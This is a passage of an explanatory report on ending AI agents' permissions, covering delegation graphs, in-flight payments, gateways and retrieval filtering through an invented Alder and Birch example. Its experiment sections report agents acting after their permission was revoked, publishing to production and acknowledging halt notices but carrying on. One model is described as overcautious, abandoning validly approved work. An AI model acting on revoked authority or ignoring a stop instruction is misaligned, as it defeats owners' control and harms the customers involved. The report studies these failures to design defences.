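| All 96 pairs | 57 | 94 | 61 | 88 |

With the full history and room for analysis, the two models got 90 and 86 of the 96 pairs right. The exact record fitted within the limit every time, so lack of space does not explain the poor results from memory. A slight difference in instructions may account for some of the gap, because the models were warned that their own notes might be incomplete.

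Gemma's errors had at least two causes, so better notes would fix only some of them. In the cascading cases, its notes failed a consistency check in all 32 pairs, for example by including a passed-on grant but omitting the grant it depended on. In the expiry cases, its notes were good enough for the tested decisions in 30 pairs, but Gemma answered only 15 of those correctly.

The researchers also tested a *hard gate*, a program that checks each proposed action against a trusted record before it takes effect. Qwen3.6 worked through 128 histories without the gate and 128 with it, and attempted eight unauthorised actions each time. All eight took effect without the gate, and none did with it. But the model got no pairs right in either run. A gate cannot make an agent attempt a permitted action that it has wrongly refused.

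This is a strong argument for keeping the invented agents' delegation graph in ordinary software and checking it there. The gate still needs the full record, so an operator who gives it only a list of current permissions gains little from installing it.

### Cases outside the benchmark

The main benchmark covers a narrow form of delegation, in which each passed-on grant depends on one particular earlier grant. It excludes cases in which the giver loses that earlier grant but keeps access by another route.

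Suppose a bookkeeper and a finance director at Alder have each authorised the accounts agent, and it passes access to the sub-agent under the bookkeeper's grant. The bookkeeper then withdraws that grant. The delegation graph still has a path to the sub-agent through the finance director, so a service that requires only a path will keep the sub-agent's access in place. A service that ties the sub-agent's grant to the bookkeeper's will end that access. Both rules are defensible, and Alder should find out which one its supplier uses.

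The mathematical model also leaves out groups, explicit prohibitions, permissions that require several approvals, and permissions that cover a range of resources. It assumes that anyone who may use a resource may also pass on that access, which many companies would not allow. It also assumes that every event is genuine, so it does not cover stolen keys or forged grants. The experiments used synthetic histories built on a few fixed patterns. Their scores show which kinds of failure occur but are a poor estimate of how often a company's agents would make these mistakes.

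### The independent-support rule

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a rule for deciding who should lose access. An agent loses it only if every path from the owner used the revoked grant. To apply the rule, a program finds everyone the owner can reach before the revocation, removes the grant and repeats the search:

*agents that lose access = agents reachable before − agents reachable after*

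In history A, the accounts agent and the sub-agent both lose access. In history B, only the accounts agent does.

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for connecting agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, and 13 included an agent with more than one grantor. They then simulated 320 withdrawals in which a shared agent still had another grantor. The agent kept its access every time under the rule and lost it every time under a cruder method that removed everything downstream. Both results follow from how the methods work, and many of the 320 cases are repeats, so the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

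Their survey of existing software is better evidence that the problem arises in practice. Of 47 workflow graphs from 28 third-party applications, 31 had at least one component that several others led into. The graphs show the order of steps rather than permissions, so they suggest only that shared agents are common.

The rule is harder to apply if the invented sub-agent also checks invoices for Birch. When Alder ends its contract, Birch's grant is still valid. If the operator keeps a single graph of which agents may run, the sub-agent is still connected to Birch and keeps running, possibly with Alder's key still in its settings. The fault is in the graph rather than the rule, because Birch cannot authorise anyone to read Alder's ledger. With a separate graph for each permission, the sub-agent loses access to Alder's ledger and keeps access to Birch's. Liu and colleagues record the customer,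 resource and action with each grant, which makes that separation possible.

*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines such a shared worker. Deleting it would destroy valid work for the remaining customer, but leaving it unchanged could let it keep using the old customer's authority while appearing to use the remaining customer's. The paper's protocol allows the worker to continue only if the system switches it, in a single step, to a source of authority that does not depend on the old customer. For the invented sub-agent, that means attaching its remaining work to Birch's grant and cancelling its Alder key. Work it had already started for Alder has to be handled separately.

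Revoking several grants at once can also go wrong. Suppose history B is the true one, and Alder cancels both of its grants at midnight. A program that checks each cancellation separately against Friday's graph will find both times that the sub-agent still has access by the other route, either the direct grant or the path through the accounts agent. If the program combines the two results, the sub-agent keeps its access although no path remains.

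When several grants are cancelled together, a system can avoid leaving agents with access they should lose by removing all the grants before it searches for paths, or by updating the graph after each removal. In nearly 40,000 simulated sets of revocations, Liu and colleagues found that working out each revocation separately and combining the results left at least one agent with access it should have lost in about 21% of cases. They generated the graphs at random, so the percentage would differ in real systems, but the problem is relevant at the end of a contract, when a customer cancels many grants together.

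The rule applies only where any one grant is sufficient. If Alder requires two managers to approve the agent's power to make payments, the agent should lose that power when either manager withdraws approval. Liu and colleagues exclude such arrangements, which need a different calculation.

Applying the rule across companies also requires trustworthy records from all of them. In VERA, the grantor's organisation signs each grant, and the recipient's organisation signs a complete list of the grants it has accepted. An outside service can then check that nobody has hidden a surviving grant, without consulting a central register. In the prototype, finding the affected agents in a graph of 2,000 took about two milliseconds, and checking the signed proof took just under half a second. Speed is therefore unlikely to be an obstacle, but it may be hard to get Alder, the operator and Birch to keep compatible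 records.

### The case for removing everything downstream

A blunt cascade avoids most of these difficulties. It removes access from the agent that held the revoked grant and from every agent that received access through it, directly or indirectly, without checking whether they have other grants. An administrator only has to trace grants outward from the first agent, and doesn't have to find every other path back to the owner.

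Its mistakes are also easier to notice. An agent that wrongly loses access stops working and somebody complains, while access kept by mistake may go unnoticed for months. If an attacker has taken over the accounts agent, every grant it made is suspect, and leaving those grants in place while someone studies the graph would be reckless.

A blunt cascade interrupts legitimate work. In Liu and colleagues' LangGraph workflows, it removed too much access for an average of 47% of the grants tested. Among randomly generated graphs, an average of about 6 agents wrongly lost access in the smallest, sparsest ones and about 80 in the largest, densest ones. An operator who has seen one revocation halt several customers' work may hesitate to revoke access again, which is itself a security problem.

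A blunt cascade can also remove too little if it stops at an organisation's boundary. In the same workflows, a cascade confined to one organisation's records missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the correct revocations extended into another organisation. If the sub-agent runs at a subcontractor, Alder may have no record of it.

Blunt removal is accurate if each agent can have only one grantor per permission, because an agent downstream of a revoked grant then has no other path from the owner. Choi and colleagues show that the record the service needs also grows more slowly, roughly in proportion to *N* log *N* instead of *N*² for *N* principals. But agents cannot have backup grants, so an agent stops working if its only grantor leaves, even when others at the company would have approved it.

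If Alder leaves the operator altogether, a blunt cascade is probably better, provided it covers only permissions to Alder's systems and reaches every company involved. Alder wants all access to end, so any independent grant from someone at Alder should be cancelled too. If only a bookkeeper leaves and Alder's contract continues, the independent-support rule is more suitable, because the sub-agent may be halfway through the month-end accounts with the finance director's full approval.

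## Work already under way when permission ends

Revocation may not affect requests that an agent made while it still had permission. In the invented example, the accounts agent queued its supplier payment on Thursday for the following Wednesday. The payment service checked the agent's permission on Thursday and accepted the instruction.

On Friday evening the operator stops the agent's process, and the issuer revokes the token the agent used at the payment service. The operator also asks the service to cancel the payment, and the service acknowledges the request. The supplier may still receive the money on Wednesday, even though all three steps worked.

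### What the three signals prove

Cancellation is a request to stop one piece of work. Unlike revocation, it leaves the permission in place, so an agent whose payment is cancelled can queue another. Revoking the token alone leaves the original payment in the queue. Zhu and Wang compare what various shutdown signals establish, including the three in this case.

| Signal on Friday | What it proves | Why the service can still pay |
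|---|---|---|
| The agent's process has exited | One program has stopped | The payment is in the service's queue, outside that program |
| The issuer has revoked the token | The issuer no longer accepts that token | The service may not check the token again before it pays |
| The service has acknowledged the cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to act on it | The payment may be past the stage at which the service can stop it |

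The acknowledgement of a cancellation request is probably the easiest signal to misread. The Model Context Protocol and A2A, a protocol agents use to hand tasks to one another, both treat cancellation as a request that the other side tries to carry out. They can hardly guarantee cancellation, since the work may have finished before the request arrives.

Sometimes no reply arrives. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a grant after a timeout blocks a retry but doesn't show whether the service completed the original request. Suppose the operator gets no answer to its cancellation request and assumes that the payment has stopped. Alder then pays the supplier from another account on Monday, and the supplier receives a second payment on Wednesday.

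Some services can cancel a submitted request, some can recognise a duplicate, and some can report whether a request completed. Alder needs that report to find out what happened, and should treat the money as possibly spent until it has one.

### Cancelled tasks that keep running

The operator's own software can also report a cancellation too early. Developers usually build agents on a framework, a ready-made package that runs the model and its tools and includes a cancel function. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested six open-source frameworks with small programs that contained no language model. Each program started a tool, cancelled the run and recorded whether the tool's action still took place.

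In all five Python frameworks, including LangGraph and the OpenAI Agents SDK, a tool running on a separate thread completed its action after the framework had reported the cancellation, because the framework had stopped waiting for the thread without stopping it. Tools written so that Python could interrupt them did stop in the three frameworks where Khan tested them. In the JavaScript version of LangGraph, even interruptible tools kept running.

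Timeout behavior varied more. In three frameworks, the action went through after the program had reported a timeout. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had happened. The OpenAI Agents SDK rejected timeouts on tools it could not interrupt, which at least warns the developer.

The damage from one such failure is limited to the action in progress, but that action could be the payment instruction itself. Khan's remedy is a separate program that every action must pass through. Once someone cancels a run, the program blocks any further action from it. Provided that no tool could bypass it, the program prevented every failure Khan had measured, and it added about a millisecond per write.

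### How far a revocation has to travel

Many organisations put gateways between their agents and tools. A gateway is a program that checks each call, and it often keeps its own copy of who is allowed to do what. A revocation therefore has to reach every gateway. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide its progress into six stages:

1. The issuer records the revocation.
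2. The issuer's system queues a message about it.
3. The receiving system acknowledges the message.
4. The receiving system verifies the message and stores it.
5. Every gateway that might accept the old permission starts refusing it and confirms this.
6. Independent records show that no forbidden action took effect through those gateways during a set period.

The researchers built a system with eight gateways and two receiving systems, each responsible for four gateways. They blocked the connection between one receiving system and its gateways. That system still acknowledged and stored the revocation, but its gateways did not receive it. Of 225 calls that should have failed, 112 went through, and all 112 changed a file or database. The result was the same in all 30 repetitions, and in 30 more on a second set of machines. When the researchers restored the connection, the gateways refused every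 call.

The experiment shows that a revocation can look complete to both the sender and the receiver while half the gateways don't enforce it. The 112 calls can't be used to estimate how often revocations fail, because the researchers chose which gateways to cut off.

A live agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, kept making calls after the revocation. When the gateways were working properly, it made 31 calls across 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the connection was blocked, it made 344 calls, which all went through and caused 145 changes. If a supplier tells Alder that a revocation is complete, Alder should ask whether the gateways have confirmed it.

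### Zhu and Wang's shutdown protocol

The invented payment has already passed any gateway and is now inside another company's system. Zhu and Wang designed a protocol for this situation. Its purpose is to establish that one customer's old authority can no longer cause any new action, even if the agent continues to work for someone else. It has five steps:

1. A permanent ledger marks Alder's current authority as retired. The same entry fixes the list of services, channels and messages in transit that the shutdown must cover.
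2. From that point, nobody can create, pass on or enlarge a grant under the retired authority. If Alder rehires the agent, it has to issue a grant under a new version number.
3. Each service that could still act places a barrier in its own log. It refuses any action under the retired authority that comes after the barrier and issues a receipt for each relevant action it accepted before.
4. The services account for every message in transit. Each message has a unique identifier, and the sender's record must match exactly one outcome: accepted, refused at a barrier or expired.
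5. A verifier combines the services' signed reports and returns one of three verdicts: finished, not finished or unknown.

The barriers are needed because a ledger entry can't change every service at the same instant. Between the entry and the barrier, a service may still accept an action from an agent that received its permission earlier. The protocol allows this but requires a receipt, so nobody can later deny that the action happened.

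Accounting for messages keeps Alder from wrongly concluding that nothing is outstanding while a payment is in transit. Suppose the operator's scheduling system reports that it has no outgoing payments, then sends one a moment later. The payment service reports that it has no incoming payments just before this one arrives. Both reports are true when made, but neither includes the payment in transit. The protocol matches individual identifiers instead of counting messages because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out in a count.

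Whether the invented payment goes through depends on when the payment service last checks permission. If it checks again on Wednesday before sending the money, the barrier will stop the payment. If Thursday's check was the last one, the payment counts as accepted before the barrier. The service issues a receipt and sends the money on Wednesday, and the verdict can still be "finished" because the old authority can't cause anything *new*. Alder would have to stop that payment through the service's cancellation procedure or ask the supplier for a refund.

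The verifier returns "not finished" if it finds any work still open under the old authority, even when other reports are missing. If it finds no such work but lacks evidence, it returns "unknown". Neither verdict changes to "finished" just because time has passed.

Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on local software, using harmless records in place of real payments. In the most informative comparison, a worker process scheduled an action before anyone intervened, then acknowledged a cancellation but attempted the action anyway. The action succeeded in both runs that used only cancellation and in the run that retired the authority without adding a barrier. It failed in both runs that added the barrier. The barrier also held after a restart and against a process that had opened the ledger before the authority was retired.

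All 17 test cases produced the outcomes the researchers had registered. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 and rejected all 44 altered records, even though the researchers had recalculated the checksums to make them look consistent. This is good evidence that the software follows the design. No outside service took part, so the results are not evidence of how banks or payment companies behave.

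The protocol can't certify a service that offers no reliable way to check or block its pending work. From outside, a service that has dropped the payment may look exactly like one that will send it on Wednesday, so the correct verdict is "unknown" until the service provides better evidence. The verdict also stays "unknown" if the service never comes back online. Alder would benefit from finding out what a payment service can report before it lets an agent queue payments there.

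### The gap between the check and the action

Even a service that checks again on Wednesday can make an unauthorised payment. Suppose it correctly confirms Alder's approval at nine o'clock, but Alder withdraws the approval before the service sends the money two seconds later.

Systems differ in how late a revocation can still stop an action. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) describes two possible cut-offs. In the simpler version, a revocation stops a call only if it arrives before the system admits the call. In the stricter version, the system checks again immediately before the action. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (2026) proposes recording revocations and the preparation of actions in one ledger, so that their order is always clear. An action can't start if the revocation came first, but an action that was already prepared continues, even after a crash.

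An early cut-off is clear to everyone and may be good enough for a call that takes half a second. But if the system admits a payment on Thursday and sends it the following Wednesday, revoking permission during those six days would not stop the payment.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, proposes *commit-time authorization*, which closes the gap by making the check and the action a single indivisible step. A database can do this with a transaction, in which either the check passes and the change takes place, or nothing happens. The service must find at least one complete, current justification for the exact action. A justification has five components:

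| Component | What the service checks | In the invented payment |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact action | The finance director has approved the payment and not withdrawn it |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval are still true | The invoice is the version she saw |
| Dependencies | Earlier steps that the approval requires are complete | The sub-agent has finished checking the invoice |
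| Binding | The request matches the approved action | The supplier, bank account and amount are the same |
| Eligibility | The agent may still act by this route | Nobody has cancelled the agent's task |

Some policies need only a grant and a binding, and the other components are optional. The components often come from different systems, since the approval service doesn't track whether the invoice has changed and the ledger doesn't record whether the finance director has changed her mind.

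Problems of this kind have occurred in existing products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 published security advisories for flaws, all since fixed, in the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code and the agent platform OpenClaw. In 12, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with different arguments. In the other five, an approval remained usable after something important had changed. In one of these, a queued OpenClaw action still ran after the operator had tightened the policy. Thirteen of the advisories concern OpenClaw, so the collection doesn't show how common such problems are across products.

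### How two approvals can authorise something nobody approved

A service can check every component, find each one valid and still reach the wrong answer. Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a support ticket, but Alder's invoice works equally well.

The finance director gives approval 3 for the payment when the invoice record is at version 7. A clerk then notes that some of the goods arrived damaged, which brings the record to version 8. The director looks at version 8 and gives approval 4, but later withdraws it, and nobody remembers to withdraw approval 3.

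On Wednesday, a careless service checks separately for a live approval and for evidence that an approval was based on the current invoice. It finds approval 3 and the version number attached to approval 4. The service pays because both items are genuine and current. But approval 3 was for an outdated invoice and approval 4 no longer exists, so no live approval covers the payment as it now stands.

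The mistake comes from checking the components separately. The safe rule and the unsafe one sound much alike:

*Safe: there is one justification in which every component is valid.*

*Unsafe: for every component, there is some justification in which it is valid.*

The safe rule can be applied only if each piece of evidence names the approval it belongs to and the service rejects any set that names more than one approval. This relies on the issuing systems labelling evidence correctly and never reusing an identifier. The rule still allows legitimate alternatives. If a second director has separately approved the payment on the basis of version 8, that complete approval is enough, whatever happened to the other two.

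Santos-Grueiro built a test case of this kind for LangChain, a widely used agent framework. The software rejected the mixed approval but allowed the action when the identifier check was removed. The problem appears only in constructed cases, and none of the 17 advisories describes it. Still, it could plausibly arise from connecting several systems that each work correctly, and checking the identifiers takes little effort.

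### Reservations that outlast a revocation

A single transaction is straightforward when one service holds both the approvals and the payments. If Alder's approvals are in a separate system, the payment service can't lock that system while it pays.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which is a signed, short-lived permission to take one exact action once. The approval service issues it after checking the justification. The payment service uses up the reservation in the same step as the payment. It doesn't need to contact the approval service again, so it won't detect a later revocation.

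In one test, the approval service issued a reservation at tick 10 of a simulated clock, with expiry at tick 12. The owner revoked the approval at tick 11. The payment service would still accept the reservation until the end of tick 12 and refused it at tick 13. The longest possible delay between issue and use is

*lifetime of the reservation + 2 × largest clock error*

If a reservation lasts ten seconds and clocks are accurate to a hundredth of a second, that is 10.02 seconds. A self-contained access token has a similar weakness, but it can cover thousands of calls, while a reservation covers one action.

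Short reservations leave less time for a revocation to go unnoticed, but some expire before the service can use them. When sixteen workers changed separate records on cloud machines, about 96% of attempts finished within a 100-millisecond limit and nearly all within 300 milliseconds. When one program ran all sixteen workers on a desktop computer, almost none met the 100-millisecond limit.

In the invented payment example, when the reservation is issued matters more than exactly how long it lasts. The approval service should issue it on Wednesday, just before the money goes out. A reservation issued on Thursday and valid for a week would recreate the original problem. If even a reservation lasting a fraction of a second is too long, the two services need reservations that the owner can revoke, or a way to complete the action together.

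### How models behave when permission changes mid-task

Agents could avoid many of these problems by stopping when their permission ends. Santos-Grueiro tested whether they do, using 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to records. The instructions allowed a change only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions.

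Each model faced 36 such changes with no signal, 36 with a factual notice, and 36 with a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often each model completed the task with an action it no longer had permission for.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it checked the status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
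| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

The figures for Claude Fable 5 leave out runs that Anthropic's filters blocked as possible cybersecurity work, so they cover a selected group of tasks.

In many of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change in permission, so the high numbers there don't mean that the models were defying their instructions. But in 14 of the 36 cases, the agent's ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change. The models had checked once and didn't look again, and they completed between 8 and 13 of those cases without permission (6 of 11 for Claude Fable 5).

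Notices greatly improved the results. The improvement also holds for every model when comparing only pairs of runs that were identical up to the change. In 12 of Qwen's 15 remaining failures, the model had sent the final change together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive.

The status tool mainly helped the model that used it regularly. GPT-5.6 Sol checked it after the change in almost every run, and its unauthorised completions fell nearly as far as they did with a notice. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked it in a third of its runs, and its unauthorised completions fell by about a quarter.

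Models can also be too cautious. In a simpler test, they had to decide whether to go ahead with an action after seeing whether its record was still valid. GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead with only 4 of the 215 actions whose records were invalid, but it also abandoned all 54 whose records were valid. It called for another check of those records, which the test didn't allow.

A direct request to stop may work less well. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave agents a routine server check and sent a halt notice after one or two commands. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 runs. They never mentioned the notice when it appeared in a command's output, and when it appeared as a message in the conversation, they acknowledged it every time but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of its runs. These are old models, so the rates may not apply to current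 ones, but the runs show that an agent can acknowledge an instruction without following it. A program that ended the run as soon as the notice appeared worked in all 120 attempts, across six models.

### What happened when the service checked

Santos-Grueiro also gave the models two longer coding tasks on OpenHands, an open-source platform for software agents. Each agent had to fix a bug, test the fix and publish it to production. In some runs, the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production after the agent had read the approval. The instructions said that an agent without production approval should publish to a staging area, which it had separate permission to use.

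When the publishing service didn't check the grant, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 published to production in all 12 runs. Their code passed its tests, so anyone judging only the finished work would have counted all 12 runs as successes. None of the agents checked the grant's status before trying to publish.

When the service did check, it refused all 12 attempts. The agents then published to staging in 11 runs and stopped in the other. When the owner announced the revocation, they published to staging every time. The agents were therefore still useful after a refusal, though the instructions had given them a clear alternative. Gemma and Qwen rarely finished these tasks even with valid permission, so their results are little help in understanding revocation.

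Ordinary measures of success can miss changes an agent makes after its permission ends. Santos-Grueiro added a revocable approval to three tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service work, and withdrew it just before the agent's first change. Four of the five models made unauthorised changes in all 12 of their runs. The benchmark's official scoring still gave them full marks, because it checks only the final state of the database.

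### Why enforcement belongs at the service

Operators should notify an agent whenever they revoke a permission. The notice can help a capable model avoid wasted work and find an approved alternative, but only if it arrives before the model decides what to do next and the model follows it.

Permission can end after the model has made its last decision. In LangChain's standard approval process, the model proposes an action, a person approves it and the software carries it out. Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the underlying facts between the last two steps. LangChain didn't check again, so all 28 resulting actions went through without valid permission. A more obedient model would not have prevented this, because the model had no turn in which to react. A check added at the tool and the service blocked all 28 actions.

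The check also has to happen in the same step as the action. In a set of 24 cases, half of them unauthorised, an ordinary last-minute check of the record stopped only 3 of the 12 unauthorised actions. Services that checked the full justification as part of the action stopped all 12 and allowed all 12 legitimate ones. The refusals are unsurprising, since the services and the scoring applied the same rule. It is more useful to know that strict checking didn't block legitimate work. Compared with a simpler check of the same policy, Santos-Grueiro's checking software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

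A service can enforce only the conditions its owner included. If Alder's policy doesn't mention the invoice version, the service will pay an outdated invoice. An agent that finds another route to the bank avoids the check. A failure in the approval system can also hold up payments that everyone wants. These limitations are serious, but Alder can reduce them by improving its policy and systems, without predicting what a model will do.

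In the invented case, the best protection is a payment service that checks on Wednesday whether Alder still approves. With that check in place, Alder can block the payment by withdrawing approval at any time before the money leaves, even if the operator forgot to stop the agent, revoke its token or cancel the payment.

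## Retrieval access: searching documents the agent may no longer read

A document search may never check the system where the documents' owner sets permissions. It reads from an index, which holds a copy of the documents and often a copy of the list of who may read them. In our invented example, if Alder removes the accounts agent from its contracts folder on Friday, the agent may still find Alder's contracts through the operator's index on Monday, when it is working for Birch.

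### How retrieval works

The operator's software builds the index in advance and searches it whenever the agent needs information:

1. The software opens each document and splits the text into passages, often a few hundred words long.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into an embedding, also called a vector. Passages with similar meanings get similar vectors.
3. The software stores each vector in the index with the passage's text, or a pointer to it, and any labels, such as the customer's name.
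4. When the agent searches, the same embedding model turns the query into a vector.
5. The index finds the passages with the closest vectors, for example the best ten.
6. The software pastes the text of those passages into the model's prompt.

A common measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

*similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)*

Here *q* is the query's vector and *d* is the passage's. The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom adjusts for their lengths. A score of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and a score near 0 usually means the texts have little in common.

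Comparing a query with millions of passages is slow, so many large indexes use a graph called HNSW. It links each passage's vector to some of its near neighbours, and the search follows these links towards the vectors closest to the query. This is much faster but occasionally misses a good passage.

The similarity score takes no account of permission. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, express the missing requirement as a second condition. A secure search returns a passage only if

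*relevance(query, passage) > threshold* **and** *permission(reader, passage) = permit*

A system that checks only the first condition will put Alder's contract ahead of Birch's whenever Alder's wording is closer to the question.

### How access lists get lost or out of date

The program that builds an index usually reads the documents through its own account, which can open the whole folder. If it copies only the text, the index has no record of who was allowed to read each passage.

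Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes software that keeps that information by copying each document's permissions from SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage system, into the search index. The index then uses them to filter the results of each query. Removing the agent from the folder changes the permissions in SharePoint, but the index keeps the old ones until the software copies them again. The passages stay in the index even after that, since other people at Alder may still need to search them.

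The delay has three parts:

*total delay = wait for the next copy + time to update the index + time until searches use the update*

Suppose the hypothetical operator copies permissions every night at 2 a.m. If Alder removes the agent at 9 a.m., the first part of the delay, the wait for the next copy, is 17 hours on its own. Operators can shorten this wait by having the document system send a notice of each change as it happens, but they still need regular full copies in case a notice is lost.

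The type of label also affects how easily an operator can end one agent's access. Some indexes list the permitted readers on each passage. If 40,000 passages name the accounts agent, the software has to update all 40,000, and the agent can still find any passage the software misses. Other indexes label each passage only with its owner, and the search compares that label with the customer the agent is serving. The operator then has to change only the record that links the agent to Alder.

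Arceo and Narsing use owner labels of this kind. Their guarantee assumes that the labels never change and that the login system links every credential to the right customer. The second assumption is most likely to fail just after a role change. If the operator forgets to update the agent's record on Monday, the filter will work as designed and still give Alder's contracts to an agent working for Birch.

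### One query under four designs

Suppose the operator keeps both customers' contracts in one index. On Monday the agent searches for the usual penalty for paying a packaging supplier late, and its software requests ten passages. Of the ten best matches, six come from Alder's contracts and four from Birch's. Birch's contracts contain many other relevant passages that rank lower.

| Where the operator enforces permission | What reaches the prompt | Passages the agent may use |
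|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 6 Alder, 4 Birch | 4 |
| Separate index for each customer | 10 Birch | 10 |
| Filter during the search | 10 Birch | 10 |
| Filter after the search, with 10 candidates | 4 Birch | 4 |
| Filter after the search, with 25 candidates in the same proportions | 10 Birch | 10 |
| Instruction to the model to ignore Alder's passages | 6 Alder, 4 Birch | 4 |

**Separate indexes** make it simple to end a contract. The operator withdraws the agent's access to Alder's index and can later delete the whole index without affecting Birch. The agent must lose that access because software still connected to both indexes can search both. Arceo and Narsing object to the cost of separate systems for every customer, which grows with the number of customers even if some rarely search. Separate indexes also work poorly when an agent moves within one company. If the agent moved from purchasing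 to payroll at Alder, the operator would need an index for each department and a copy in each index of any document both departments use.

**A filter during the search** restricts it to passages with a permitted label, so Alder's passages take up none of the ten places. The database must support this kind of search, and the filter relies on the labels in the index, which may be out of date.

**A filter after the search** finds the best matches first and then removes the forbidden ones. It can check each candidate against the current permission record instead of the index's copy. A permission service such as OpenFGA can provide that check whichever vector database the operator uses. The drawback is that the filter may leave too few results, as it does in the example. The operator can compensate by fetching more candidates:

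*candidates needed = results wanted ÷ share of candidates that the agent may read*

To return ten results when 40% of candidates are permitted, the software needs to fetch 25 candidates. But the average share across the index is a poor guide, because forbidden passages tend to cluster around particular topics. In *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) hid 30% of an index and fetched twice as many candidates as they needed. When they hid passages at random, 0.7% of searches returned too few results. This rose to 8% when they hid passages with similar meanings, and to 26% when they chose the hidden passages to match the test queries. Fetching four times as many candidates solved the problem in all three cases.

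Fetching extra candidates and then removing those the agent is not allowed to read may leave too few results in a very large index. Arceo and Narsing fetched 25 candidates to get five results. With 100 passages in the index, the filtered search found all the passages it should have. With 1,000 it found 10% of them, and with 50,000 it found 0.2%. Their data was synthetic, so the decline may be less steep in a real collection, but testing this design on a small sample could be very misleading. Databases that filtered during the search did not have this problem.

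**An instruction to the model** leaves all six Alder passages in the prompt. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, notes that ordinary permission rules can hardly control what a model writes once it has the text. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that access decisions should follow fixed rules outside the language model, and the available evidence supports this. In a related test on stored memory in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a prompt-based defence reduced unsafe actions from 42.1% to 36.0% of trials, while a filter prevented all of them.

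Checking the model's answer for copied text is not enough either. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that removed wording copied from protected documents. The program eliminated long verbatim copies, but an attacker who asked three questions, adapting each to the previous answer, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from one model. Birch's staff would not need Alder's exact wording to learn what penalty Alder had agreed to.

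### What the leakage experiments measured

Arceo and Narsing created three customers with 100 documents each in a shared index, then sent 300 queries in which a user from one customer looked for another's documents. Without a filter, between 98% and 100% of those queries returned at least one forbidden passage, compared with none when the filter was on. The filter also blocked all 90 queries that tried to trick the system, for example with a false claim of authority, because the search applied the same rule whatever the query said. The filter added about 19 milliseconds to each search.

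The queries targeted other customers' documents, so an agent doing ordinary work for Birch would probably retrieve Alder's documents less often. The zero result is also nearly guaranteed if the labels are correct and the filter works, so the comparison is more useful for showing where the filter should run. Filtering requested by the agent's own software worked equally well in the test, but faulty or compromised software could skip it. A filter on the search server would still apply.

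According to Liu and colleagues' survey of 118 studies, Namboothiri (2026) found that, with filtering after the search, unauthorised context was exposed in 86.1% of queries. This much-quoted figure does not show that the filtering failed. The survey's results table lists it as a structural leak rate, which counts queries for which the search *retrieved* unauthorised passages. In the invented example, the search for packaging penalties would count as a leak because six Alder passages were among the candidates, even if the filter then removed all six.

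The survey lists separate rates of 41.3% and 29.5% for answers that contained telltale keywords from unauthorised documents. Some forbidden text therefore seems to have reached the model in Namboothiri's tests, but much less often than 86.1% of the time. All the rates fell to zero when the system checked permission before it searched.

In a larger experiment, *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) compared several ways of selecting stored records for a model and checked what reached the prompt. Without permission checks, 82% of 100,000 prompts contained at least one forbidden item. With a filter, none did, whether it ran before or after the ranking. Filtering also improved the results for permitted items, since forbidden ones no longer took their places. This is good evidence that filtering after the search can keep forbidden text out of the prompt if the software applies the filter every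 time.

In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Budigi and Sirigiri (2026) simulated a system in which application code filtered the results after the search, and included the kinds of bugs that such code can have. Two of the 1,000 queries (0.2%) leaked another customer's data. None did when the database applied the filter as part of the search.

Budigi and Sirigiri attribute the improvement to row-level filtering by the database. Databases can enforce this through row-level security, where an administrator attaches a rule to a table and the database adds it to every query. The query printed in their paper instead contains an ordinary condition on the customer's identity, which a programmer has to include each time and could forget. The 0.2% also depends on the bugs the researchers chose to simulate. Their result is a reasonable argument for moving the filter into the database, but weak evidence of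 how often real systems leak or how well row-level security prevents leaks.

### Passages that stay searchable after a revocation

Xu and colleagues tested what happens immediately after someone withdraws a passage. They were studying how to remove malicious documents from an index, so they hid passages from every reader instead of revoking one agent's access. Either way, the search has to start applying a changed label.

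On Milvus Lite, a small version of the vector database Milvus, a filter inside the index still returned withdrawn passages in about 29–48% of the checks made immediately after permissions changed. This filter used the permission labels stored with the vectors, and searches did not use the new labels immediately. A filter that ran after the search returned no withdrawn passages, because it looked up each passage in a separate record of current permissions, where the change took effect at once.

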